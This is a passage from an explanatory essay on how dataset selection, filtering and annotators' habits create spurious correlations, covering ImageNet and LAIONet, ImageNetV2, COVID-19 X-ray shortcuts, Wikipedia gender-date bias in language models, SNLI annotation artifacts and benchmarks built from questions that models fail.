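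In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less similar to each other than ImageNet's were, as measured by their CLIP vectors. The models also did worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

Shirali and Hardt explain this with two causal graphs. In both, the class gives rise to an image X and a text T, and the text affects selection. In the graph for ImageNet, a further arrow runs from the image to selection, because the workers saw the image. Without that arrow, selection tells us nothing about an image beyond what its text already does:

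P(X | T, S=1) = P(X | T)

Selecting images by their captions alone can limit the correlations that selection adds to a dataset. Suppose a hundred photographs have the caption "my new guitar", some showing the guitar against a white wall and others showing it half hidden behind a cat. A filter that uses only captions has to treat all hundred alike, so it can't favour white walls. A worker who sees the pictures can favour them, and if many workers do, white walls will become correlated with the label "guitar". Shirali and Hardt recommend selecting by short descriptions when variety matters.

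Selecting images by caption can change which kinds of images represent a class, because caption writers choose what to mention. Hardly anyone mentions the spoons in a photograph of a family dinner, so pictures with "spoon" in the caption will tend to show one spoon in close-up. Shirali and Hardt reason that selecting by caption should not change the images of a class much, because a caption holds much less information than an image. This limit is weaker than they suggest, since the presence or absence of a single word in the caption can separate two very different sorts of picture.

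### Evidence that the image affected selection

Shirali and Hardt ran three tests of the extra arrow in ImageNet's graph. One used ImageNetV2, for which Recht and colleagues later tried to repeat the making of ImageNet with new photographs. Several workers judged each candidate image, and its *selection frequency* is the share who picked it as correctly labelled. ImageNetV2 has three versions, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. The version with the lowest frequency was about as varied as LAIONet. As the frequency rose, the images became less varied and more like ImageNet's. This test is the most direct of the three because it changes how strictly workers judged the images and leaves the rest of the process much the same.

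Another test used the original captions, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's images. Most captions matched their image's class, but a substantial minority did not. For these, at least 5% of the other classes matched the caption better on average, so the caption alone is unlikely to be why the image was included.

For the remaining test, Shirali and Hardt found the LAION image whose text was most similar to each recovered caption. If only text had mattered, these images should have been about as varied as ImageNet's, but they were significantly more varied in almost 70% of classes. However, ImageNet's captions came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users may post different pictures from those elsewhere on the web, even under the same captions. This test can't separate that difference from the effect of the workers.

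LAION's own filter used CLIP to check how well images matched their texts, so images had some effect on selection into LAIONet too, although its causal graph has no arrow for this. The filter probably made LAIONet's images more alike. If so, the comparison with ImageNet understates the effect of selecting by image.

### When the scores used for selection are noisy

ImageNetV2 also shows how random errors in a selection score can bias a dataset. Recht and colleagues built it to check whether models do as well on new images as on the originals. To avoid choosing harder images, they matched the two sets by selection frequency. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they took four of their ten new goldfish pictures from candidates in that range. The models' accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower on the new images.

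Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching did not work as intended. Recht and colleagues had estimated each selection frequency from about ten workers, so an image might get nine votes out of ten whether 75% or 95% of all workers would accept it. The candidates from Flickr were mostly poorer matches for their labels than ImageNet's images, which had already been through a selection process. A Flickr candidate's high score was therefore more likely to be inflated by chance than the same score for an ImageNet image.

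Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If we flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads all ten times and look identical to the rigged ones. We can tell them apart only by flipping them again.

The measured score is a collider because it depends on both an image's true selection frequency and luck. Among images with the same score, true frequency and luck are negatively correlated, just as writing and links were among documents with the same total.

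Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the bias in a simplified model. They assume that the candidates' true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. ImageNet's selection frequencies follow a similar curve shifted upwards. If n workers judge each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched dataset has the intended distribution, and the rest has the distribution of the unselected candidates. With α = β = 2, the rest makes up 29% of the dataset if ten workers judge each image and 9% if forty do.

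To measure the real bias, they had 40 workers judge every ImageNetV2 image and a sample of ImageNet images. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas Recht and colleagues had found 71% and 73%. Both figures rose, perhaps because the new study screened its workers. But the workers could not tell which dataset an image came from, so the reversal of the gap is good evidence of bias.

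Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the new frequencies cut the loss of accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Forty votes still leave some noise, so Engstrom and colleagues also estimated the remaining bias. The *jackknife*, which recalculates a result with one worker left out at a time, gave a loss of 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the noise gave 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. The figure depends on their assumptions, but a simpler experiment supports the explanation. When they repeated the matching with five of the original votes per image instead of ten, the loss grew from 12 to 14 points.

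About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore come from how Recht and colleagues chose the images. Someone who saw only the original figures might have concluded that models had adapted to the quirks of ImageNet's test images over years of use. Shirali and Hardt's test with the three versions does not have this problem, because it only needs the versions' selection frequencies to be in the right order.

### X-rays pooled from different hospitals

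Curators can also introduce correlations between features and a label by combining existing collections, without looking at individual images. Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, taking positive cases from one source and negative cases from another.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset from 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. An image's source therefore determined its label. The source also affects the image itself, because hospitals position patients differently and use different lettering to mark left and right, and published figures may contain arrows. Because the curators chose images by the combination of label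 and source, lettering became correlated with COVID-19 in the dataset.

This correlation comes mainly from selection, although DeGrave and colleagues call it confounding. It would be much weaker in a random sample of chest X-rays from all hospitals. Taking the same ratio of positive to negative cases from each hospital would have avoided it.

The models did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image to test whether the lettering contributed. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, while the positive image's fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. These factors come from one pair of images, so they show that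 the model used the markers but not how much it usually relied on them.

DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler models lost as much as complex ones, so network size did not explain the loss. The images taken from publications might have made the task easier by showing more obvious disease, but the loss persisted when the researchers counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

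Models trained on the second dataset also did badly elsewhere, even though its positive and negative cases all came from the Valencia region. The negative cases came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods.

A model can exploit an image's source even if the source leaves no visible marks. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patient characteristics from medical images and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 for random guessing). For chest X-rays, the AUC was at least 0.98 for sex and at least 0.92 for age and race. If a curator takes positive cases from a hospital with older patients than the hospital that supplies the negative cases, a model can use signs of age in the X-rays to predict the disease, even if the curator erases all the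 lettering.

### Who gets a Wikipedia page

In text datasets, selection often begins with who gets written about. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, argued that this selection had taught early language models a false correlation between gender and dates. The proportion of girls among newborns hardly changes from year to year. But having a Wikipedia page requires some fame, and fame requires what McMilin calls access to resources. Women's access was much worse in 1801 than in 2001. Because gender and date both affect access, and access affects who has a page, gender and date are dependent among people with Wikipedia pages.

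McMilin's follow-up, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, explains this with a guessing game. You can't guess the gender of a random person born in 1801 better than chance, but if the person comes from a random Wikipedia page, you're more likely to be right if you guess a man.

McMilin tested whether BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), two models trained to fill in hidden words, had learned this correlation. She gave them sentences such as "___ was a teenager, in 1953", with years from 1801 to 2011, and recorded the probability they gave to male and female words. The correlation between the year's position in the list and the probability of a female word was 0.83 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa.

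Such high coefficients show that the trend was steady, but do not measure its size. Each point was an average over 36 sentences, which removes much of the scatter. For male words, the correlations were only −0.12 and −0.29, so "she" gained probability without "he" losing much. McMilin notes that both models predicted more gendered words of either kind for years after 2000, which accounts for part of the rise. Still, the balance shifted towards women in later years, as her explanation predicts.

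McMilin found similar patterns for countries, ordered by a ranking of gender equality, and then tried to isolate the effect of selection. RoBERTa had trained on everything BERT had, plus other data that included web pages popular on Reddit, a site made up of forums called subreddits. If selection into Reddit discussions had linked forum topics to gender, only RoBERTa should have learned the link. She gave both models the names of subreddits, ordered by how many of their commenters were women. BERT's coefficients were roughly a fifth to a tenth of RoBERTa's.

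This comparison is weak evidence because RoBERTa was trained on much more text and might have learned more about the topics themselves. The list also included "nfl" and "relationships", which may interest men and women to different degrees in the population as well. McMilin acknowledged the problem with the topics and left subreddits out of the follow-up because she could not confidently identify neutral ones. The follow-up used more sentences and added smaller versions of both models. The correlations with dates and countries appeared again, with no clear trend as models got larger.

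The argument depends on gender being independent of dates and places in the population. This is a good assumption for dates if the population is everyone who has ever lived. It is less good for some countries on McMilin's list, such as Saudi Arabia, where adult men far outnumber adult women because of migrant workers. It also fails for dates if the population is everything written in English. Writers have paid more attention to men for most of history, so even a random sample of English writing would link early dates to "he", and that correlation would exist in the population too.

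Pronoun conventions are another possible cause. Until recently, many writers used "he" for a person whose gender they didn't know, so older texts would contain more male pronouns even if they discussed men and women equally. McMilin's results fit her explanation but don't rule this one out. A stronger test would compare models trained on the same texts with and without a correction for who gets a page.

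### Filters that score text

The builders of language models usually start with an archive of web pages and discard most of it. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of how training data represents African American Language, lists 16 filters used for this. Some keep only pages in one language. Others use a small classifier to estimate quality, or ask a large language model to judge it. The quality filter for Google's PaLM model was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. A web page was therefore more likely to get into PaLM's training data if it resembled something Wikipedia's editors or Reddit's users had already selected.

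A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so each document supplies both the inputs and the labels. A filter that scores whole documents depends on both, so it can change how often particular words follow others. A filter that depended only on the inputs would be fairly harmless.

*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that classifier-based filters may remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language. This makes dialect rarer, and it can also correlate dialect with other features. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 web pages are in dialect, and that 20% of pages are about technical subjects, whether or not they are in dialect. A hypothetical filter prefers both technical subjects and standard English:

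| Kind of page | Pages | Share the filter keeps | Pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, technical | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Dialect, everyday | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| Standard, technical | 1,800 | 60% | 1,080 |
| Standard, everyday | 7,200 | 30% | 2,160 |

In the filtered dataset, 60% of the dialect pages are technical, compared with 33% of the standard ones. A model trained on this dataset would learn that people who write in dialect mostly discuss technical subjects.

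A filter for educational value could have a similar effect. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes FineWeb2-Edu-Ro, a Romanian dataset of texts with an estimated educational value of 3.5 or higher. If an informal style lowers this estimate and a scientific subject raises it, informal texts will need a more scientific subject than formal ones to reach 3.5.

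### Filters that compare images with text

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) describes how two large datasets of images and captions were selected. OpenAI collected 400 million pairs to train CLIP. It kept a pair only if the caption contained an entry from a list of common words, phrases and names, and it allowed each entry at most 20,000 pairs. This selection used only captions, so it could not choose between images with the same caption. The makers of LAION then used CLIP to score pairs from the web and dropped those in which the image and caption did not match well. Their selection therefore depended on both the image and the caption, as well as on what CLIP had learned from the pairs OpenAI selected.

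This matters if CLIP's scores vary with something unrelated to whether a caption is right. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers used CLIP to search a set of photographs with descriptions that did not mention gender. About 64% of the results showed men. A filter that only removes poor matches may be less biased than a search.

Even a small bias can build up over repeated filtering, though. Suppose that, among correctly captioned pictures, a filter keeps 50% of those showing male surgeons or female nurses but only 40% of those showing female surgeons or male nurses. The odds ratio between being a man and being a surgeon rises by a factor of (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.4 × 0.4), or about 1.6. Filtering the remaining pictures twice more at the same rates would bring it to about 3.8 times its original value.

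Some methods filter repeatedly, using a model that learns from the data it has selected. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that this tends to select examples that confirm what the model has already learned, and uses a data-mixing strategy to counter it. Starting each round from the unfiltered pictures would stop the factors from multiplying, but the bias could still grow if each round of training strengthened the model's preference for male surgeons.

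## How do annotators' procedures tie words to labels?

Filters select from photographs and web pages that already exist. For some language tasks, hardly any suitable examples exist, so researchers pay people to write them. The best-studied case is *natural language inference*, in which a system receives a *premise*, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a *hypothesis*, and has to label how they are related. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if it might be true or false.

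### How workers wrote SNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, contains 570,152 such pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues describe how they made it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers captions from a collection of Flickr photographs, without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave three examples for the caption about the dogs: "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

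Each caption serves as the premise for one hypothesis of each kind, so the premise alone gives no information about the label. Nothing in the procedure prevents the hypothesis from giving such information. A worker who has to write hundreds of false sentences will soon find a few quick ways to do it, such as writing that the people in the photo are asleep.

Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs in SNLI. The majority label matched the writer's intended label in 91% of cases, so most of the dataset's labels are right.

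### Guessing the label without the premise

Two groups independently trained classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses alone. If the hypotheses contained no information about the labels, these classifiers could do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% with a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a neural network. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources, both groups reached between 52% and 56%, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

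Some single words nearly settle the label. These are from the counts by Poliak and colleagues:

| Label | Telltale words, and how often a hypothesis with the word has this label |
|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument (90%), least (90%), humans (88%) |
| Neutral | tall (93%), competition (88%), because (83%) |
| Contradiction | nobody (100%), sleeping (88%), cat (84%) |

The workers' shortcuts are easy to guess from the list. To write something that must be true, they made the caption vaguer, changing a guitar to an instrument or three people to "at least" two. To write something that might be true, they added a detail or a motive. To write something false, they denied the caption or replaced the activity it described. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that "cat" is associated with contradictions because so many of the photographs show dogs.

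Some of the annotators' habits probably came from their instructions. The example of a true sentence replaces dogs with "animals" and the field with "outdoors", and the example of a sentence that might be true adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". All three kinds of change are common in SNLI.

Hypothesis length also correlates with the label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About 9% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, which suggests that some workers wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption.

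Gururangan and colleagues also tested three of the best systems of the time, which received both the caption and the hypothesis. The systems scored 92% to 93% on the test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 69% to 73% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the systems relied heavily on artifacts. This is likely, but the gap overstates the reliance if the first group was also easier to label by comparing the two sentences, as it is when a hypothesis repeats half the caption.

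A hypothesis-only classifier can also succeed for reasons unrelated to annotators' habits. Poliak and colleagues tested one on ten datasets and beat the baseline on six. One of the six includes hypotheses about whether something in the premise was sentient. The classifier correctly predicted that experts were and that a campaign was not, a distinction that depends on facts about the world rather than about annotators. In another dataset, a program had created false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, and many were ungrammatical. A high score therefore shows that the hypotheses contain clues to the labels, but researchers have to examine those clues to find out where they came from.

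### Recognising the annotator

Workers share some habits and differ in others. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied the habits that differ between workers, using MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (on science) and CommonsenseQA. They first added the identity of each example's writer to a model's input. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI and from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA. On CommonsenseQA it rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could be due to chance.

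Knowing which worker wrote a MultiNLI hypothesis probably helped the model interpret the words, because one worker may usually contradict a premise with the same wording that another uses to add a detail. The worker's identity can't have helped by itself, since each worker wrote all three kinds of hypothesis.

A model can often recognise who wrote an example. Geva and colleagues trained one to identify the five most productive writers in each dataset. They scored it by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

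They then tested models on writers whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for groups of five new writers. To check whether new writers' questions were just harder, they took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10 to 30 percent of each writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples hardly changed on MultiNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points in both question datasets, so the questions weren't inherently hard.

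MultiNLI had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, while OpenBookQA had 84 writers, one of whom produced 24% of the questions. SNLI had more writers than MultiNLI, so its artifacts probably come more from habits that many workers share than from one person's style.

### What later work finds

The systems in these experiments are long out of date, but the artifacts are in the data, and a stronger classifier detects more of them. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports that BERT reaches 72% accuracy on SNLI when given only the hypotheses.

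Proebsting and Poliak also replaced the workers with three language models from 2023, giving GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B a slightly reworded version of SNLI's instructions and a third of its training captions. BERT then correctly predicted 86% to 96% of the labels without the premises. The models' word choices were more uniform than people's. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions. Knowing which of ten words a hypothesis contained was enough to classify over 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly, while ten words barely helped with SNLI.

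Bad labels don't explain this, because when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's, but only 84% of Mistral's. The models didn't copy SNLI either, since their sentences shared few words with the human ones for the same captions. Yet a BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%). People and GPT-4 had followed the same instructions and used some of the same shortcuts, but GPT-4 had used them more consistently.

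Two other studies seem to conflict with this evidence. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT and two similar models scored no better than the baseline on MultiNLI when the researchers removed the premises. This result doesn't show that the hypotheses contain no clues, or that the models ignore them when a premise is present. The models had learned from complete pairs and lost the premise only at test time, and a model may give the same label to everything when the input is of an unfamiliar kind.

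The same problem affects *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about South-East Asian cultures. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts because two general-purpose language models, given only the hypotheses, got F1 scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. But those models had not trained on the hypotheses, so they had no chance to learn the habits of whoever wrote them. Training a classifier on the hypotheses alone would be a stricter test.

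Changing the instructions might help, but the evidence so far is weak. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried other ways of getting people to write hypotheses, and hypothesis-only accuracy fell. But according to the paper, the new examples may just have been of lower quality, and the training sets were small. Researchers still train hypothesis-only classifiers, partly for use in methods that teach a second model to ignore the artifacts, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

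### Does writing count as selection?

*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) suggests that artifacts can come from selection bias in the preparation of a dataset. SNLI's workers were selecting sentences even though they made them up and did not pick them from a list. Thousands of sentences, including "The dogs are indoors", "Both dogs are standing still" and "There is only one dog", would have been false of the two dogs in the field, and the worker supplied one. Price calls this preselection, as when a magazine commissions only certain kinds of article. The population consists mostly of sentences that nobody wrote.

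Measurement error does not explain SNLI's artifacts well, since other workers mostly agreed with the labels, and "Nobody is in the pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. Gururangan and colleagues remark that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect. The problem is which correct examples the dataset contains.

One could also say that the label caused the words, since workers knew which label they had to write for. This description is equally good and involves no collider. The odds-ratio rule holds under both descriptions, but SNLI is hard to compare with its population because nobody can count the sentences that workers might have written.

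One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested offers a rough substitute. Like SNLI, it uses captions of Flickr photographs, but its makers adapted the hypotheses from other captions and asked people only to label them, not to write sentences to fit a label. The hypothesis-only classifier did no better than the baseline of 42.4%, and the words most closely tied to a label were mostly weak clues. For example, 51% of the hypotheses with "sitting" were contradictions. This suggests that the writing task, rather than English or the photographs, produced most of SNLI's strong links between words and labels. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the dataset has only about 10,000 pairs, which gives a classifier much less to learn from.

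### Treating the worker as a filter

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) assume a population in place of the missing one. Their model has two labels, 0 and 1, and x = 1 means that an example contains a certain word. They assume that an example containing the word is equally likely to have either label in the population, so P(y=1 | x=1) = 1/2. A worker draws a candidate from this population. If it contains the word and has label 0, the worker rejects it with probability r and draws again. Every candidate that is not rejected goes into the dataset.

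Suppose the word is "nobody" and label 1 means contradiction. In the model, the worker then thinks of true and false sentences with "nobody" equally often, but usually discards the true ones. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a first approximation to the outcome of many kinds of bias, and do not claim that anyone thinks this way.

It is easy to work out what enters the dataset. Of 2,000 candidates with the word, 1,000 have label 1, and all of them enter. The other 1,000 have label 0, and 1,000 × (1−r) of them enter. The share with label 1 is therefore

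P(y=1 | x=1, S=1) = 1/(1 + (1−r)) = 1/(2−r)

Drawing again doesn't change this share, because the replacements come from the same population and go through the same filter.

The odds-ratio rule gives the same answer. The selection probability is 1−r for examples that have the word and label 0, and 1 for the other three combinations, so the selection factor is (1 × 1)/((1−r) × 1) = 1/(1−r). We assumed that the odds ratio in the population is 1, so the odds ratio in the dataset is 1/(1−r). For example, if a worker rejects half of the examples that have the word and label 0, then r = 1/2 and the odds ratio in the dataset is 2.

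As with other selection bias, collecting more data in the same way will not help. Among n examples with the word, the share with label 1 varies by chance around 1/(2−r), with a variance of

(1−r)/((2−r)² n)

Gardner and colleagues print this formula with the whole fraction squared. That can't be right, since with r = 0 it would make the variance of a fair coin's share of heads 1/(16n) rather than 1/(4n). The error doesn't affect their argument, because the variance still shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the share approaches 1/(2−r), which equals 1/2 only when r is 0.

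More data does make the bias easier to detect. The usual measure is a *z-score*, which is the distance between the observed share and 1/2, divided by the standard deviation that the share would have if there were no bias:

z = (observed share − 1/2) × 2√n

If we put in the expected share, 1/(2−r), we get z = r√n/(2−r). With r = 0.1, the share is 0.526, so in a hundred examples with the word, about 53 would have label 1 instead of 50, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The z-score reaches 5 only at about 9,000 such examples.

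| Probability of rejection, r | Share with label 1 | Odds ratio in the dataset | Examples needed for z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 1.01 | 990,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 1.11 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 2 | 225 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 10 | 37 |

Gardner and colleagues write that realistic datasets will deviate further from their assumption as the datasets grow. More accurately, the deviations become easier to detect.

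Hiring more workers can reduce bias if each worker avoids different combinations, because their biases partly cancel in the pooled dataset. Gardner and colleagues point out that this fails for biases the workers share, such as those that come from the instructions. The same reasoning may explain why hypotheses written by a language model are so easy to classify. A dataset written entirely by GPT-4 has, in effect, one annotator, so no other annotator's habits offset GPT-4's.

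### The test on SNLI

Gardner and colleagues calculated a z-score for each of the 28,000 distinct words in SNLI, using 1/3 instead of 1/2 as the expected probability of each label because there are three labels. With so many words, some would look biased by chance, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. A word then needs a z-score of about 5 to count as an artifact.

A very large number of words passed the test, many of them far less suspicious than "nobody". "For" and "to" had the highest z-scores for neutral hypotheses, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These words appear with their labels only somewhat more often than expected, but they are so common that chance can't explain the difference. The result for "to" fits annotators' habit of adding a purpose, as in the puppies running "to catch a stick".

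The test treats every occurrence of a word as an independent draw, but sentences by the same worker are not independent. The z-scores are therefore probably too high, especially for rarer words that a few people used repeatedly. This matters less for a word like "to", which workers will have used whatever their writing habits.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether models learn these links by giving single words to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI. They entered each word once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT's confidence in the label was higher for the high-scoring words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. A similar model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size showed a difference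 of only 2.2 points for entailment.

The experiment shows that the model tends to predict certain labels when given a single word. Gardner and colleagues used single words because swapping words within real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense, but they acknowledge that the model may treat the same words differently in a real sentence. The groups of 50 also probably mix weak links with strong ones, so we can't tell from the figures how much the weak ones matter.

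### Are all single-word correlations spurious?

Gardner and colleagues justify the assumption of equal shares by arguing that understanding language is a *competency problem*, a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. They reason that meaning depends on how words combine. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

They apply this even to the word "amazing" in film reviews. They accept that "amazing" may go with praise in a random sample of real reviews, and that someone who wants to sort reviews should use it. But they want to test whether a machine understands how people express opinions, so the population they have in mind is an ideal test, in which "amazing" is as common in complaints as in praise, rather than the reviews that people write.

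Requiring each word to appear equally often with every label is a reasonable standard for an exam, but it makes the z-score harder to interpret. A high score shows that a word's split across labels isn't equal, but it shows that annotators caused the difference only if the split was equal in the population.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that Gardner and colleagues blame annotators too readily, and that correlation is the wrong test of whether a model should ignore a word. The argument uses a small grammar that generates sentences about food. Each sentence names a dish and describes it with an adjective, which may be negated. The label is whether the sentence is favourable.

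Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that a dataset of 1,000 sentences has 400 favourable and 100 unfavourable ones about pizza, and 100 favourable and 400 unfavourable ones about sushi. The word "pizza" is then correlated with the favourable label, since 80% of the sentences about pizza have it. But the label doesn't depend on the word, because changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a given sentence never changes the label. "The sushi is delicious" is just as favourable as "the pizza is delicious".

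The opposite can also happen. Suppose the sentences about one dish are equally divided between four types:

| | delicious | disgusting |
|---|---|---|
| **is** | favourable | unfavourable |
| **isn't** | unfavourable | favourable |

Half of the sentences with "delicious" are favourable, and so are half of those with "isn't", so neither word on its own is correlated with the label. But changing either word reverses the label, so the label depends on both.

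Real writing is far less balanced than this. If a tenth of favourable sentences and a tenth of unfavourable ones contain "isn't", then 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are favourable. This can happen even if no annotator is biased, because people say that food is delicious more often than they say that it isn't disgusting. Eisenstein concludes that single words will be uncorrelated with labels only in very rare circumstances, and that finding the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject. The best words to target are those that predict the label without affecting it. "Pizza" is a better target than "amazing", because a town could easily dislike pizza but is unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

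Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a related distinction. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. If the premise says that a sum compounds over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but "The differential will grow" does not. A model should therefore take "not" into account without predicting "contradiction" whenever the word appears.

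Joshi and colleagues showed that this difference has practical consequences by erasing information about specific features from a trained model's internal representations. Erasing information about whether a hypothesis contained "!!", which they had added to some hypotheses, hardly affected accuracy. Erasing information about how many words the two sentences shared reduced it sharply, because shared words do bear on whether one sentence follows from another. The added exclamation marks are an extreme case of irrelevance, though, and many words will fall between these two cases.

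*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) objects on more practical grounds to the standard that Gardner and colleagues set. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, equal shares of each label are hard to achieve, and equalising the labels for one feature may skew them for another.

These objections are convincing against the claim that all single-word correlations are spurious, but they don't show that SNLI has no spurious ones. "Nobody" does affect the label, since "Nobody is in the pool" and "A boy is in the pool" can't both be true. Captions usually describe somebody doing something, so even an unbiased writer might use "nobody" in false sentences more often than in true ones. But "Nobody is asleep" is true of children playing football, and SNLI's workers seldom wrote sentences like that. Joshi and colleagues attribute the link between negation and contradiction to both the meaning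 of the words and the workers' habit of negating the premise. How much each contributes depends on how often "nobody" would appear in true sentences if workers had no such habit, which we can't measure from SNLI.

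## What happens when examples are kept because models fail on them?

As language models approached perfect scores on standard tests, researchers began to build harder tests by keeping only the questions that existing models got wrong. A model may fail on a question because the question is hard or because the *key*, the answer recorded as correct, is wrong. Failure is therefore a collider, and keeping only the failed questions conditions on it.

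### How wrong keys build up

Suppose a test maker has a pool of 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. A model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly and fails on 190. On the 50 questions with wrong keys, the model's answer matches the key only 5% of the time, so it fails on an average of 47.5 of them. If the test maker keeps only the questions the model fails, 20% of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the pool.

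A better model makes this worse:

| Sound questions the model answers correctly | Sound questions kept | Questions with wrong keys kept | Share of the test with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 47.5 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 83% |

As models improve, they answer more of the sound questions, so fewer of those are kept. Questions with wrong answer keys stay in, because knowing more chemistry doesn't help a model guess a wrong answer. The same procedure therefore yields worse data with better models. Keeping only questions that several models all fail has a similar effect, since together the models can answer more of the sound questions than any one of them can.

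Selection also creates a negative correlation between difficulty and wrong keys. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are hard, and 5% of both hard and easy questions have wrong keys, which is 10 hard questions and 40 easy ones. The model answers every easy question correctly and every hard one incorrectly, so it is marked wrong on the 40 easy questions with wrong keys and the 190 hard questions with correct keys. On the 10 hard questions with wrong keys, its answer matches the key a quarter of the time, so it is marked wrong on seven or eight of them. The test then contains about 198 hard questions, of which 4% have wrong keys, and 40 easy questions, all of which have wrong keys.

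Wrong answer keys are probably more common among hard questions even before selection, because question writers make more mistakes on them. Keeping only the questions that models fail on would then weaken or reverse this positive correlation between difficulty and wrong keys.

### Humanity's Last Exam

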